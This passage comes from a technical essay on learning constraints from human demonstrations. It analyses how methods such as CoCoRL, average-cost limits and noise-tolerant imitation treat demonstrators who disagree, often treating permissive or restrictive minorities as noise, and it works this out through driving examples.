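| Policy | Speeding | Too close | Driver A | Driver B | In the hull of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's demonstration | 0.2 | 0.8 | permits | forbids | yes |
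| B's demonstration | 0.8 | 0.2 | forbids | permits | yes |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 | forbids | forbids | yes |
| Careful driving | 0.1 | 0.1 | permits | permits | no |

Every point strictly between the two demonstrations, including the midpoint, breaks both drivers' limits. CoCoRL therefore permits a range of driving that neither driver accepts. It also excludes the careful driving that both accept, because nobody demonstrated it.

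A pooled hard constraint with full coverage gives the union of permissions, and CoCoRL goes beyond that. If $\overline{F_i}$ is now the set of policies that demonstrator i permits, full coverage gives

$$S = \mathrm{conv}\left(\overline{F_1} \cup \dots \cup \overline{F_n}\right) \supseteq \overline{F_1} \cup \dots \cup \overline{F_n}$$

where conv stands for the convex hull. The two sides are equal if the demonstrators differ only in how strict they are. Drivers who accept speeding in 10%, 20% and 30% of steps, and who agree about everything else, simply get the loosest of the three limits. The surplus appears when people care about different things, as A and B do.

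More demonstrations do not necessarily help. If Driver C keeps to both limits and demonstrates the careful driving at (0.1, 0.1), the hull becomes a triangle. In 75% of its area both costs exceed 0.2, which all three drivers would forbid.

Whether an agent would choose such a policy depends on the new reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the best point in the hull is always at a corner (or along a whole edge, if there is a tie), and the agent drives like one of the demonstrators. Lindner and colleagues note that with linear rewards and an unchanged task and environment, their method returns the same policies as copying the demonstrator who scores best. But if the reward also depends on something these features leave out, such as the destination, the best policy can lie anywhere in the hull, including at the midpoint.

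### A permissive outlier and a restrictive insider

With many demonstrators, the full hull has redundant corners that cause numerical problems, so Lindner and colleagues build it up gradually. Their algorithm starts from a randomly chosen demonstration and repeatedly adds the one farthest from the current hull. It stops when the farthest remaining demonstration is within a set distance of the hull, or when the hull reaches a maximum number of points. If the demonstrators share a constraint, the smaller hull is as safe to use because it lies inside the full hull.

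If constraints differ, the procedure picks the most extreme demonstrator almost at once. Suppose 99 drivers speed in between 0 and 20% of steps, and one speeds in 80%. If the algorithm starts from one of the 99, the other 98 are at most 0.2 away and the outlier is at least 0.6 away, so it adds the outlier next. With a stopping distance of 0.25, it then stops. One ordinary driver and the outlier define the whole safe set, and the agent may speed in up to 80% of steps. A smaller stopping distance would not remove the outlier, because the outlier is a corner of the full hull.

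A restrictive demonstrator cannot lower the upper limit. A driver who, out of conviction, speeds in only 1% of steps lies within the other drivers' range. Once the algorithm has added drivers on both sides of her, her distance from the hull is zero, and deleting her recordings would leave the full hull unchanged. If she never speeds and everyone else does, she becomes a corner of the hull, but this only extends the permitted range downwards.

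Lindner and colleagues also describe how to identify policies that are certainly unsafe, if every demonstrator earns as much reward as the shared constraint allows. This inference can fail badly when limits differ. Suppose two drivers both enjoy speeding, but one limits herself to speeding in 20% of steps and the other to 80%. Because the learner assumes they share a limit, it treats the first driver as free to speed in 80% of steps and infers that she prefers to speed less. It then concludes that a constraint must have stopped her from going below 20%. It would therefore classify speeding in fewer than 20% of steps as unsafe, which is the opposite of what she believes. CoCoRL does not use this classification to choose a policy, but Lindner and colleagues suggest using it to measure how ambiguous the demonstrations are.

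Chance can create outliers too. A driver who speeds in 10% of steps on average may do so in 40% of a single trip, and an algorithm given only that trip would place her at 0.4. Lindner and colleagues discuss a cautious remedy, which is to keep only the points that would be in the hull for all true values within the margins of error. Anyone with few recordings, dissenter or not, would then extend the safe set less.

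### Experiments with different goals and the same limits

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids. Twenty goal cells gave rewards, and four constraints limited how often the agent could visit ten other cells. The demonstrators valued the goals slightly differently, but all obeyed the same four constraints. The tests used the original grid, a grid with new goals, and a grid where the agent moved differently. In this last test, a fifth of the actions were random during learning and none afterwards.

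Over 100 random repetitions, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and with more demonstrations these approached the best safe policy. Copying the best demonstrator worked equally well until the movement rules changed, when it became unsafe. Lindner and colleagues also tried three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour and here had to represent the constraints as penalties, but none learned safe policies. Part of the difficulty is that penalties can't always enforce such constraints. For example, if constraints allow each of two actions at most half the time, only an even random choice between them is safe. But any ordinary reward has a best policy without randomness, which here would always take the same action.

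The driving experiment simulated a four-way intersection. A car could be speeding in at most 20% of steps, too close to another car in 20%, off the road in 10% and in a collision in 5%. CoCoRL built its hull from these four features. The simulated drivers differed in destination and in their preferences for speed and heading. In one test, CoCoRL learned from drivers who turned left or right and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones.

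CoCoRL's policies were safe throughout and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but ignored the limits on speed and distance. Lindner and colleagues ran this experiment with only five random seeds.

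These results are good evidence that CoCoRL can separate constraints from goals. But all the simulated drivers had the same four limits, so the results don't cover drivers who disagree about them. Lindner and colleagues say the method's main limitations include assuming that demonstrations are safe and needing suitable features, and they leave unsafe demonstrations to future work. When limits differ, a demonstration can be safe under one driver's constraint and unsafe under another's. The proof would hold again if the developer kept only demonstrations that satisfy everyone's constraint. In the example with Drivers A, B and C, this would leave only C's point.

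### A limit on the average cost

CoCoRL represents each demonstrator as a separate point, but a method for soft constraints can lose the distinction between demonstrators. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, by Ashish Gaurav and colleagues, limits only the average cost over runs, so a single run may exceed the limit. Gaurav and colleagues see this as a way to allow for noisy sensors and occasional violations by the expert.

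Their method assumes that the reward is known and alternates between two steps. It trains a policy that earns as much reward as possible while its expected cost stays at or below a fixed limit β. It then adjusts the cost function to make the policies found so far more expensive, while keeping the expert's expected cost at or below β. In the theory this is the cost of one expert's policy. In the pseudocode it is a mean over all the trajectories τ in the data set D:

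$$J_E(c) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\tau \in D} c(\tau) \le \beta$$

If the recordings come from several people, the mean is taken over people as well as occasions. Suppose 95 drivers never overtake on the right and five do it ten times per trip. With one recorded trip each and a cost of 1 per overtaking, ignoring discounting, the 95 each have a cost of 0 and the five each have a cost of 10. The mean is 0.5, which is no driver's cost. A limit of 0.5 would let the agent overtake on the right once every two trips on average, which the 95 consider forbidden, while the five would find the limit pointlessly strict.

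The result also depends on the size of the minority. If ten drivers overtake on the right, the mean cost rises to 1 and exceeds β. The learner can halve the cost of each such manoeuvre to 0.5, which brings the mean back to the limit and lets the agent overtake on the right once per trip. With fifty such drivers, it could set the cost at 0.1 and let the agent do so five times. In this simple case, where only one act has a cost, the learned rule permits that act as often as the average demonstrator does it.

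A restrictive minority has some influence on an average cost limit, unlike on the convex hull. If 95 drivers flash their headlights twice per trip and five refuse to flash at all, the mean is 1.9 flashes per trip. The five lower the limit by 5%, although they consider every flash forbidden.

The mean also gives more weight to people with more recordings. If the five drivers who overtake on the right record ten trips each and the other 95 record one each, 50 of the 145 trajectories have a cost of 10, and the mean rises to about 3.4.

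Averaging is reasonable for one expert, whose cost may vary with traffic or luck around a level she accepts. But averaging Drivers A and B gives (0.5, 0.5) and treats that midpoint as the expert's own record, whereas CoCoRL only permits it.

Gaurav and colleagues add a refinement that may work against rare behaviour. They fit a statistical model to the experts' steps and count a step as unlike the expert if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the mean. The learner then gives more weight to trajectories with many such steps when choosing which behaviour to assign a high cost. If the data contained just two kinds of step, and all steps of the same kind were equally probable, this test would mark whichever kind was in the minority. Real data are more varied, and the limit on the mean expert cost still restrains the learner. Gaurav and colleagues report that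 the refinement improved their results only slightly.

In simulations with a known constraint, the method's mean squared error was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the earlier method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Gaurav and colleagues also applied their method to the recordings of German motorway traffic, which come from many drivers. The learned cost depends on speed and the distance to the car ahead, and it is lower for the recorded driving than the two baselines' learned costs. But there is no record of what each driver considered permissible, so this comparison cannot show whether the learned cost fits any one driver's constraint.

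### Learning from unsafe examples

Many recent methods still assume that their demonstrations are safe, including those in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Others relax this assumption by adding examples of what the agent should avoid.

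*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) builds on CoCoRL but replaces the hull with boundaries learned from labelled examples. Each example consists of a language model's internal activations for a text, labelled safe or unsafe. Computing a hull from these would take too long, because Quickhull's running time grows roughly as the number of points to the power of half the number of dimensions. The method instead trains K flat boundaries. A safe example should lie on the permitted side of all of them, and an unsafe one should lie beyond at least one, in both cases by a margin κ.

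Their formula implies a different rule for disagreements. Suppose a share q of annotators label a text safe and the rest label it unsafe. Let u be the text's score relative to the boundary in question, negative on the permitted side and positive beyond it. If the text is well within the other boundaries, its average contribution to the training loss is

$$q \, \max(0, \kappa + u) + (1-q) \, \max(0, \kappa - u)$$

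Between −κ and κ, the slope of this expression is 2q − 1. The loss is therefore lowest on the permitted side if more than half of the annotators consider the text safe, and beyond the boundary if fewer than half do. Other texts and the penalties that keep the model simple also affect the boundary, but for a single disputed text the formula amounts to a majority vote. One permissive demonstrator can decide the outcome in CoCoRL, but here one permissive annotator cannot, and neither can a minority of 40%. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) builds on the same set of boundaries and also trains on safe and unsafe samples.

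*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), a method for agents that act in an environment, adds a second collection of "non-preferred" trajectories, which show risky or unwanted behaviour. Nobody has to mark the individual risky steps, because the method predicts them using multiple-instance learning, a technique for data in which a label applies to a group of items. *OSIL* (2026) also learns from non-preferred trajectories, using a cost model that estimates how likely behaviour is to be non-preferred. Both papers report safer policies than their baselines without a loss of reward.

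These methods no longer require every recording to be safe, but someone has to decide which recordings are non-preferred. If the ninety drivers who never overtake on the right sort everyone's trips, the other ten drivers' trips go into the non-preferred collection, and the cost model learns to penalise what they do. If each driver sorts only her own trips, those ten have no reason to put any of theirs there. Sorting other people's trips would also let a restrictive minority record its objections. A driver who considers flashing headlights forbidden could mark the trips in which others do it, whereas her demonstrations alone would only slightly lower the count of flashes.

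## How tolerance for noise turns rare behaviour into error

Some recorded demonstrations contain mistakes, and most collections have no labels showing which recordings to distrust. Ilboudo, Kobayashi and Sugimoto (2021) point out in *Adaptive t-Momentum-based Optimization for Unknown Ratio of Outliers in Amateur Data* that even trained robot operators get tired, bored or distracted. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) add in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* that faulty recording equipment or deliberate tampering can also spoil the data.

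Under Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, a single accidental pass on the right gives the ban zero probability of having produced the data, even if every driver believes in it. Such an accident is nearly certain in a large set of trips. If one trip in a hundred contains a slip, the chance that none does is 37% for 100 trips and less than 1% for 500. A strong prior belief in the ban does not help, because any prior multiplied by zero is zero.

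A learner that uses real recordings must therefore tolerate some noise. But the same few trips on which someone overtakes on the right could come from a minority who think it is allowed or from a majority who are occasionally careless.

### What a small allowance for noise forbids

A simple extension of the likelihood illustrates the price. It is not any particular author's algorithm. Suppose that a share e of the trajectories ignores the constraint, and that the rest obey it:

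$$P(\xi) = (1-e)\,P(\xi \mid C) + e\,P(\xi \mid \text{no constraint})$$

Let x be a state, and let q be the chance that an unconstrained trajectory passes through it. Forbidding x makes every trajectory that avoids it more probable, by a factor of 1/(1 − q) for the share that obeys. A trajectory through x is now possible only as noise, so its probability falls to e times what it was. If m of N trajectories pass through x, the log-likelihood gain from forbidding x is

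$$G = (N-m)\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1-e}{1-q} + e\right] + m \ln e$$

The learner forbids x if G is positive. Suppose 100 drivers record one trip each on a quiet road, where a driver with no constraint would overtake on the right in 30% of trips. With e = 0.05, the first logarithm is 0.342 and the second is −3.00. G is then 0.78 if ten drivers overtake on the right (m = 10) and −2.55 if eleven do, so the learner forbids overtaking on the right only if m is 10 or less.

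Drivers who permit overtaking on the right do it in only 30% of their trips, so if 33 drivers in a hundred permit it, only about ten trips in a hundred will show it. A 5% allowance for noise can lead the learner to forbid something that a third of drivers permit.

| Assumed noise rate e | Visits expected from noise alone | Most visits at which x stays forbidden | Share of permissive drivers at the tipping point |
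|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 4 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 7 | 24% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 10 | 34% |
| 10% | 3 | 12 | 41% |
| 20% | 6 | 15 | 52% |

The tipping point lies far above the noise rate because the model allows only two explanations. Either every driver regards x as forbidden and 5% of trips are noise, which predicts 1.5 visits, or no driver regards it as forbidden, which predicts 30. Ten visits fit neither well, but they fit the first slightly better. The model does not include the possibility that a third of the drivers regard x as permitted.

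The more tempting an act is, the larger the group whose behaviour the model can treat as error, because avoiding a tempting act is stronger evidence that it is banned. For the lorry, which 72% of unconstrained drivers pass on the right, the tipping point at e = 0.05 is about 41% of drivers. For acts that tempt almost nobody, it approaches (1 − e)/ln(1/e), which is about 32% at the same e.

Without tolerance for noise, a larger pool is more likely to include the one visit that removes a ban. With a fixed noise rate, a larger pool makes rare behaviour less likely to remove the ban, because the tipping point is a fixed proportion of trajectories. If 10% of drivers permit overtaking on the right, about 3% of trips on the quiet road will show it, and the more trips there are, the less likely chance is to lift this figure above the tipping point of 10%.

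The tolerance does not help a restrictive minority. If ten of the hundred drivers regard an equally common act as forbidden, the other ninety still do it in about 27 trips, far above the threshold of ten trips. Under the earlier rule, which forbids an act when k of n people object to it, a 5% noise rate lowers k from 100 to about 66.

### A noise rate that could also be a share of dissenters

A developer who does not know the noise rate can estimate it from the data. The bracket in the formula for G simplifies to (1 − eq)/(1 − q). Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives

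$$\frac{m}{e} = \frac{(N-m)\,q}{1-eq} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat e = \frac{m}{Nq}$$

With ten visits in 100 trips and q = 0.3, the estimated noise rate is one third.

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but a share p of drivers consider overtaking on the right acceptable. Each driver records one trip, and those who accept overtaking on the right drive as if there were no ban. The chance that a randomly chosen trip passes through x is pq, so the best estimate of p is again m/(Nq). The two accounts give every possible set of trips exactly the same probability, so no amount of pooled data can distinguish them. An estimate of one third could mean either that a third of trips are errors or that a third of drivers disagree with the ban.

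The equivalence assumes that a careless trip looks like a trip by someone without the constraint. A real slip may look different, for example if the driver brakes or swerves back. Several trips from each driver would also provide information that the pooled counts lack.

Estimating the noise rate e creates another problem, because the learner can always keep the ban. At e = 1 the model is the same as one with no constraint, so adding a ban and choosing the best e can never lower the likelihood. If 24 of the 100 trips included overtaking on the right, the learner could keep the ban and classify 80% of trips as noise.

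Even with e capped at one half, a ban can override the majority. At e = 0.5, forbidding x beats permitting it for up to 21 visits, the number that 70 permissive drivers out of 100 would make. A developer who wants the majority to decide would have to check the uncapped estimate of e and drop any ban for which that estimate exceeds one half.

### Comparing the visits of experts and learners

The neural method of Anwar and colleagues starts from the same strict likelihood but tolerates some violations in practice. A network gives each state and action a value ζ between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted, and a trajectory's value is the product of the values of its steps. Because the network's output never reaches 0, a step with a value near 0 makes a demonstration very improbable but not impossible.

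Training alternates between the network and a learner that seeks reward under the current constraint. The network's parameters θ follow this gradient, where the τ are the N expert trajectories and the τ̂ are M trajectories from the learner:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j)$$

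For a network flexible enough to set the value of each state separately, the derivative with respect to ζ(x) is (E − L)/ζ(x), where E is the average number of visits to x per expert trajectory and L is the same average for the learner. The value ζ(x) rises if the experts visit x more often than the learner, falls if they visit it less often, and stops changing when the rates match.

On the quiet road, suppose each trip visits x at most once, and the learner follows the maximum-entropy model exactly. It then passes through x with probability qζ/(1 − q + qζ). Setting this equal to E gives

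$$\zeta(x) = \frac{E/(1-E)}{q/(1-q)}$$

Ten visits in a hundred trips give x a value of 0.26. If a developer then maps forbidden states with a cut-off at 0.5, as Kim and colleagues did with their own network, x counts as forbidden. It becomes permitted only when more than 17.6% of the trips pass through it, which would take about 59% of the drivers. A state below the cut-off is forbidden entirely, instead of losing permission in proportion to how rarely it is visited.

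Anwar and colleagues train the learner to keep its expected cost, the average of 1 − ζ(τ), below a very small budget instead of applying a cut-off. With a budget of 0.01 and a value of 0.26, the learner can pass through x in only 1.4% of trips. The experts do so in 10%, so the gradient raises the value until it reaches 0.9, where the learner can match them. The same ten trips thus produce 0.26 in one calculation and 0.9 in the other, and a cut-off at 0.5 would forbid the act in the first case but permit it in the second. Anyone who reads the output as a measure of how widely people accept an act has to take the training budget into account.

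In practice, other factors also affect what the method learns, including a penalty that pushes all values towards 1 so that the network forbids no more than necessary. The experiments do not test tolerance for noise, because the demonstrations come from agents that obey one predefined constraint. Anwar and colleagues also transferred a constraint learned from a four-legged robot to a robot of another shape and to one with two disabled legs. They reasoned that constraints often belong to the environment and apply to all agents, as a speed limit does. The transfer experiment does not cover constraints that belong to the agents themselves, such as a custom among drivers about overtaking.

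Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested demonstrations that break the constraint. They usually leave out any trajectory that violates the known constraint, which nobody could do for real drivers whose constraints are unknown. For this test they kept such trajectories, which they produced by making the expert take random actions. In the main example, a simulated running robot, 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained violations.

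All the methods got worse as violations increased. The method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* was the most robust, but its performance dropped sharply at 80%. Two baselines that rely more directly on distinguishing expert from learner behaviour were particularly vulnerable. Liu, Luo and colleagues leave it to future work to design a method that is robust to expert violations.

Robustness when up to 50% of trajectories violate the constraint is less surprising given that the gradient depends on the number of forbidden steps, not the number of violating trajectories. The benchmark's percentages count a trajectory with one forbidden step the same as a trajectory with 500, but the second affects the gradient 500 times as much. Random actions also lead into the forbidden region only by chance, whereas an expert who considered the region permitted would go there to earn reward,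 and might stay.

The benchmark's motorway environment treats differences between people as noise in another way. Liu, Luo and colleagues note that drivers in the same situation may behave differently because of their preferences, and they model this variation as randomness in how the traffic around the learner moves. This is a reasonable way to predict other cars, but it makes a driver's convictions about what is permitted part of the environment's uncertainty.

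### Counting trajectories and counting people

The number m in these calculations counts trajectories, so people who record more have more influence. Suppose again that ten of a hundred drivers permit overtaking on the right, that they do it in 30% of their trips, and that the learner assumes 5% noise:

| Trips per driver | Expected trips through x | Share of trips | Learner's verdict | Average of the drivers' own rates |
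|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 3 of 100 | 3% | forbidden | 3% |
| Five for each permissive driver, one for the others | 15 of 140 | 10.7% | permitted | 3% |
| One for each permissive driver, five for the others | 3 of 460 | 0.7% | forbidden | 3% |

The population and its opinions are the same in all three rows. The ten drivers can lift the ban by recording five trips each, and they could lose a permission just as easily if others recorded more trips. In a collection from a taxi fleet's cameras, people who drive for a living would far outweigh people who seldom drive.

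A developer who knows who recorded each trajectory can give each of the n people equal weight. If person i records $n_i$ trajectories, of which $m_i$ pass through x, the appropriate rate is

$$\bar E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{n_i}$$

In the neural gradient, the same correction divides each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories its demonstrator recorded. Repeated visits within a trip need a further correction, because otherwise a driver who takes ten steps to overtake counts ten times as much as one who takes a single step. Whether minority behaviour is treated as noise then depends on how many demonstrators share it, not on how much they record. A small enough minority is still treated as noise, so in the second row the correction would restore the ban, because 3% is well below the tipping point.

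### Imitation methods that rely on the majority

Researchers have studied tolerance for noise more in imitation learning, where an agent copies demonstrations without inferring a constraint. Any action the agent never takes is then, in effect, forbidden. Ordinary imitation keeps minority behaviour in proportion. If 90% of drivers pass lorries on the left and 10% on the right, an agent that matches the data exactly passes on the right 10% of the time. Noise-tolerant methods are designed to recover a single expert's behaviour, so they are meant to remove this mixture.

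Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, describe the data as a mixture of expert and non-expert behaviour:

$$\rho' = \alpha\,\rho_E + (1-\alpha)\,\rho_N, \qquad 0.5 < \alpha < 1$$

Each ρ gives the frequencies of state-action pairs. The share of the data that comes from experts, α, is unknown but must be more than half. A policy counts as non-expert if it earns less expected reward under a reward function the learner does not know.

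These two conditions can conflict when the minority is permissive. In the lorry example, passing on the right earns a reward of 2 and passing on the left earns 1. The ten drivers who pass on the right are the experts by the reward definition, but they make up far less than half the data. The other ninety are the majority, but they earn less. Tangkaratt and colleagues' theory therefore doesn't cover this case, whichever group is treated as the experts. The learner cannot detect the conflict because it does not observe the reward.

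Their method trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from a blend of non-expert data and the learner's own behaviour. The learner then earns reward for behaving in ways the classifier takes for demonstrations. The loss function is symmetric, which means that the losses for a score and for its negative always add up to the same constant. With this property, noise in the data only rescales the classifier's objective and adds a constant. The scaling factor is

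$$\alpha - \kappa(1-\lambda)$$

where κ is the degree to which the learner already resembles the expert, from 0 to 1, and λ is the share of non-expert data in the blend. If the factor is positive, the best classifier is the same one that clean, correctly labelled data would produce. Tangkaratt and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so the factor stays positive throughout training whenever α exceeds 0.5. If the intended experts supplied only 40% of the data, the sign would change once κ passed 0.8, and the classifier would begin to favour the other group.

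The non-expert data is unlabelled, so the method has to estimate which samples are non-expert. Two classifiers each receive half of the demonstrations and select examples for each other. From every 640 samples, each classifier passes on up to 128 that it scores as least like an expert's. On clean data, the standard method GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) tended to do better, and Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect that the estimated labels introduce bias.

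The noise in their experiments came from agents at earlier stages of training. They saved six versions of each simulated robot's policy, took 10,000 state-action samples from the best, and added up to 7,500 from the other five. They call the highest noise rate 0.4, although 7,500 of 17,500 is about 43%. At nominal rates of 0.2 to 0.4, their method performed best on four robot tasks, while the other methods deteriorated. An earlier method that assumes random errors follow a bell curve did poorly even at a rate of 0.1, but did well when the researchers generated errors of that kind. The results support the claim that the method can ignore unskilled behaviour. They don't show how it would treat a competent driver with a different view of the rules, because the experiments included no such demonstrator.

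### Medians and repeated weighting

Liu, Tang and colleagues make almost no assumption about what the minority does. An adversary may replace any of the state-action pairs, as long as the replaced pairs make up less than half of the data. Ordinary behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state, minimises the average prediction loss, which a few extreme samples can shift a long way. Their alternative, median-of-means, randomly divides the data into batches, calculates the average loss in each, and uses the batch with the median value.

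The batch size b must be at most 1/(3ε), so that even if every corrupted sample falls into a different batch, at most a third of the batches contain one. The median batch then behaves like clean data. Because a batch must hold at least one sample, this limit can be met only if ε is at most a third, although the definition allows any value below half. At ε = 0.2, each batch can hold only one sample.

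If the samples taken behind a lorry contain 90 passes on the left and ten on the right, ordinary cloning assigns the right a probability of 0.1. With batches of one, the median loss is that of a pass on the left, so the policy can reduce it to zero by always going left, and the ten drivers' behaviour disappears. Under this simplified objective, an action chosen 40% of the time would disappear too.

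In one set of experiments, Liu, Tang and colleagues kept the data at 60,000 samples and varied the corruption rate from zero to 20%. They picked samples at random and either set the robot's action to the limit of its range or replaced it with a random value. At every rate, their method performed nearly as well as cloning on clean data, while ordinary cloning on the corrupted data failed badly. Such corruption has no pattern across demonstrators or situations, but the median also discards consistent minority behaviour, such as that of ten drivers who overtake on the right whenever the left lane is full.

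The paper also compares the method with an earlier one, Noisy BC, which repeatedly weights each sample by how probable its action was under the previous policy. Each round multiplies the odds of an action by its original odds in the data. For the ten passes on the right, the probability falls from 10% to 1.2% and then to 0.14%. A minority of 40% falls to 31%, then 23%, and eventually to almost nothing. Liu, Tang and colleagues criticise this approach because it can wrongly reduce the weight of authentic, informative samples that the current policy predicts poorly, a description that fits deliberate minority behaviour.

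### Amateurs who may have had another method

The filter of Ilboudo and colleagues acts at a later stage, on the updates to the network. Training proceeds by gradients, each of which shows how a small batch of samples would change the parameters. Standard optimisers smooth these with a running average called momentum. Ilboudo and colleagues reduce the weight of any gradient that lies far from the average:

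$$w = \frac{\nu + d}{\nu + D}$$

D is a gradient's squared distance from the average, relative to the usual variation, d is the number of parameters, and ν sets the strength of the filter. With one parameter and ν = 1, a gradient one standard deviation from the average has a weight of 1, and one three standard deviations away has a weight of 0.2. As ν grows, the weights become equal and the filter loses its effect. An adaptive version estimates ν during training.

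Ilboudo and colleagues assume that amateurs produce less than half of the state-action pairs. Unlike the other two groups, they tested the idea on recordings of people controlling robots with hand movements. In the first task, a robot arm had to pick up a soft cube and drop it into a box. The training data contained 36 nearly perfect trajectories and 34 with hesitant or poor movements. The robust optimisers learned the task from this mixture, and when there were only 15 expert trajectories, adding the amateur data increased their success rate. When the researchers removed the amateur data and the artificial noise added to the states, the fixed filter did worse than the ordinary optimiser, while the adaptive filter did better than both.

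The second task was to turn an object half a revolution with a three-fingered robot. The training data included ten expert trajectories and 14 from amateurs, all of whom had completed the task. Amateurs therefore supplied 58% of the trajectories, which exceeds the assumed limit if expert and amateur trajectories were of similar length. One adaptive version maintained its performance when the researchers added half of the amateur data, but did worse when they added all of it. It did better when trained on the amateur data alone than on both sets together.

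Removing the experts helped, which would be surprising if the amateur data were simply bad. Ilboudo and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have used different policies that both solved the task, and that behavioural cloning handles such mixtures poorly. They also acknowledge that the adaptive rule may be flawed, and the evidence is modest, with five trained models per condition. Still, the amateurs, whom researchers had labelled as a source of noise, may have had a valid method of their own. As a next step, Ilboudo and colleagues propose sorting the demonstrations into groups without using labels.

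### Bayesian constraints and trusted reference data

Bayesian methods replace a single learned constraint with probabilities for many possible ones. These probabilities express uncertainty about which constraint is true, but not necessarily disagreement among demonstrators. In the earlier example with 5% noise, if the ban and its absence have equal prior probability, the ban has a probability of 69% after ten visits in 100 trips and 7% after eleven. After only six visits, which is what 20 permissive drivers would produce, the odds in favour of the ban are more than a million to one, even though a fifth of the drivers reject it.

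The benchmark paper by Liu, Luo and colleagues introduces a Bayesian method in which a network produces a Beta distribution for each state and action, a curve showing how probable each level of permissibility from 0 to 1 is. A flat curve would suit an action with little data, and a narrow peak at 0.5 would suit one with plentiful but divided data, although both curves have the same mean. The peak would still not show whether people disagree or make mistakes. The agent must also satisfy all the constraints sampled from the curves, which makes it cautious in both cases. On demonstrations without violations, the method broke the true constraint less often than that of Anwar and colleagues in six of seven environments. Under the motorway speed limit, for example, it did so in 24% of runs, compared with 31% for theirs.

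Recent constraint-learning methods mostly do not address noise. The uncertainty in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* concerns a single shared constraint, and the 2026 methods of Shah and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues still make no allowance for violations. By contrast, the trees in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) learn constraints without knowing the agent's goal, and the paper claims they can tolerate a limited number of negative examples, which it describes as common in human data. But an example is negative only relative to a particular constraint, so drivers who disagree about the constraint can also disagree about whether the same trip is a negative example.

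A newer imitation method no longer depends on the minority being small. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a set of reference trajectories alongside the main, possibly corrupted data. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart and gives each trajectory τ a value d(τ), which is near 1 if it resembles the reference set. The policy then learns from the main data with weights based on

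$$r(\tau) = \frac{d(\tau)}{1-d(\tau)}$$

With balanced sampling and an ideal classifier, this ratio is the frequency of such a trajectory in the reference set divided by its frequency in the main data. If 10% of the main trips but only 5% of the reference trips include overtaking on the right, those trips get a weight of 0.5 and the others about 1.06. Trips with overtaking on the right then make up 5% of the weighted data, as in the reference set. If the reference drivers never overtake on the right, the weight is zero, even if 60% of the drivers in the main data do it. The people who choose the reference drivers therefore decide which behaviour counts as corruption, whether a minority or a majority of drivers in the main data engage in it.

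## Evidence that filtering and consensus remove minority behaviour

The calculations above predict that a learner that tolerates noise will discard the behaviour of even a fairly large permissive minority. This would not be hard to test. A researcher could train a second set of simulated experts under a looser constraint in the benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues, mix them in at 5%, 20% or 40%, and record the share at which the learned constraint changes.

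A search of the literature found no constraint-inference study that measures whether filtering or consensus removes minority behaviour. The benchmark's test with up to 80% violating trajectories comes closest, but random actions produced those violations. The available measurements come from neighbouring fields and apply to constraint learning to different degrees.

### Newcomers who infer a community's rules

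Researchers who study societies of software agents work on a closely related problem called norm identification, in which a newcomer infers a community's rules by watching its members. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe an algorithm that infers each observed agent's goal and then generates other plans that would have reached it. Anything in those plans that the agent avoided becomes a candidate for a prohibition, while anything the agent did is permanently listed as certainly not prohibited. In one of their examples, the possible rule is a ban on travelling via London. If a single traveller changes planes there, the algorithm rules out that ban permanently, just as one visit rules out a constraint under Scobee and Sastry's likelihood.

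Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm starts with every possible obligation and keeps only those that every observed performance of a task fulfils, so one traveller skipping a customary step is also enough to make it discard that obligation. They say that this algorithm cannot learn norms when agents violate them, and they add an extension that can.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn unfamiliar rules from other agents' behaviour and from sanctions. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other agents. One hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule applies to everyone, and a red cross appears on any agent that breaks it. At least one of the other agents breaks the rule in every episode. In later tests, the strongest model completed its task without a violation 55.3% of the time. Models sometimes changed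 their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they made poor use of what other agents did and the sanctions that followed.

The red cross shows the newcomer directly which acts the community rejects, information that constraint learners normally lack. It also fixes in advance whose view counts. Some of the 50 rules treat three social groups differently, for example by assigning them different seats, but no group disputes these rules. In such an environment, the red cross would mark the ten drivers who overtake on the right as violators, and a good learner would be right to ignore their example.

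### Corrections that work best for common cases

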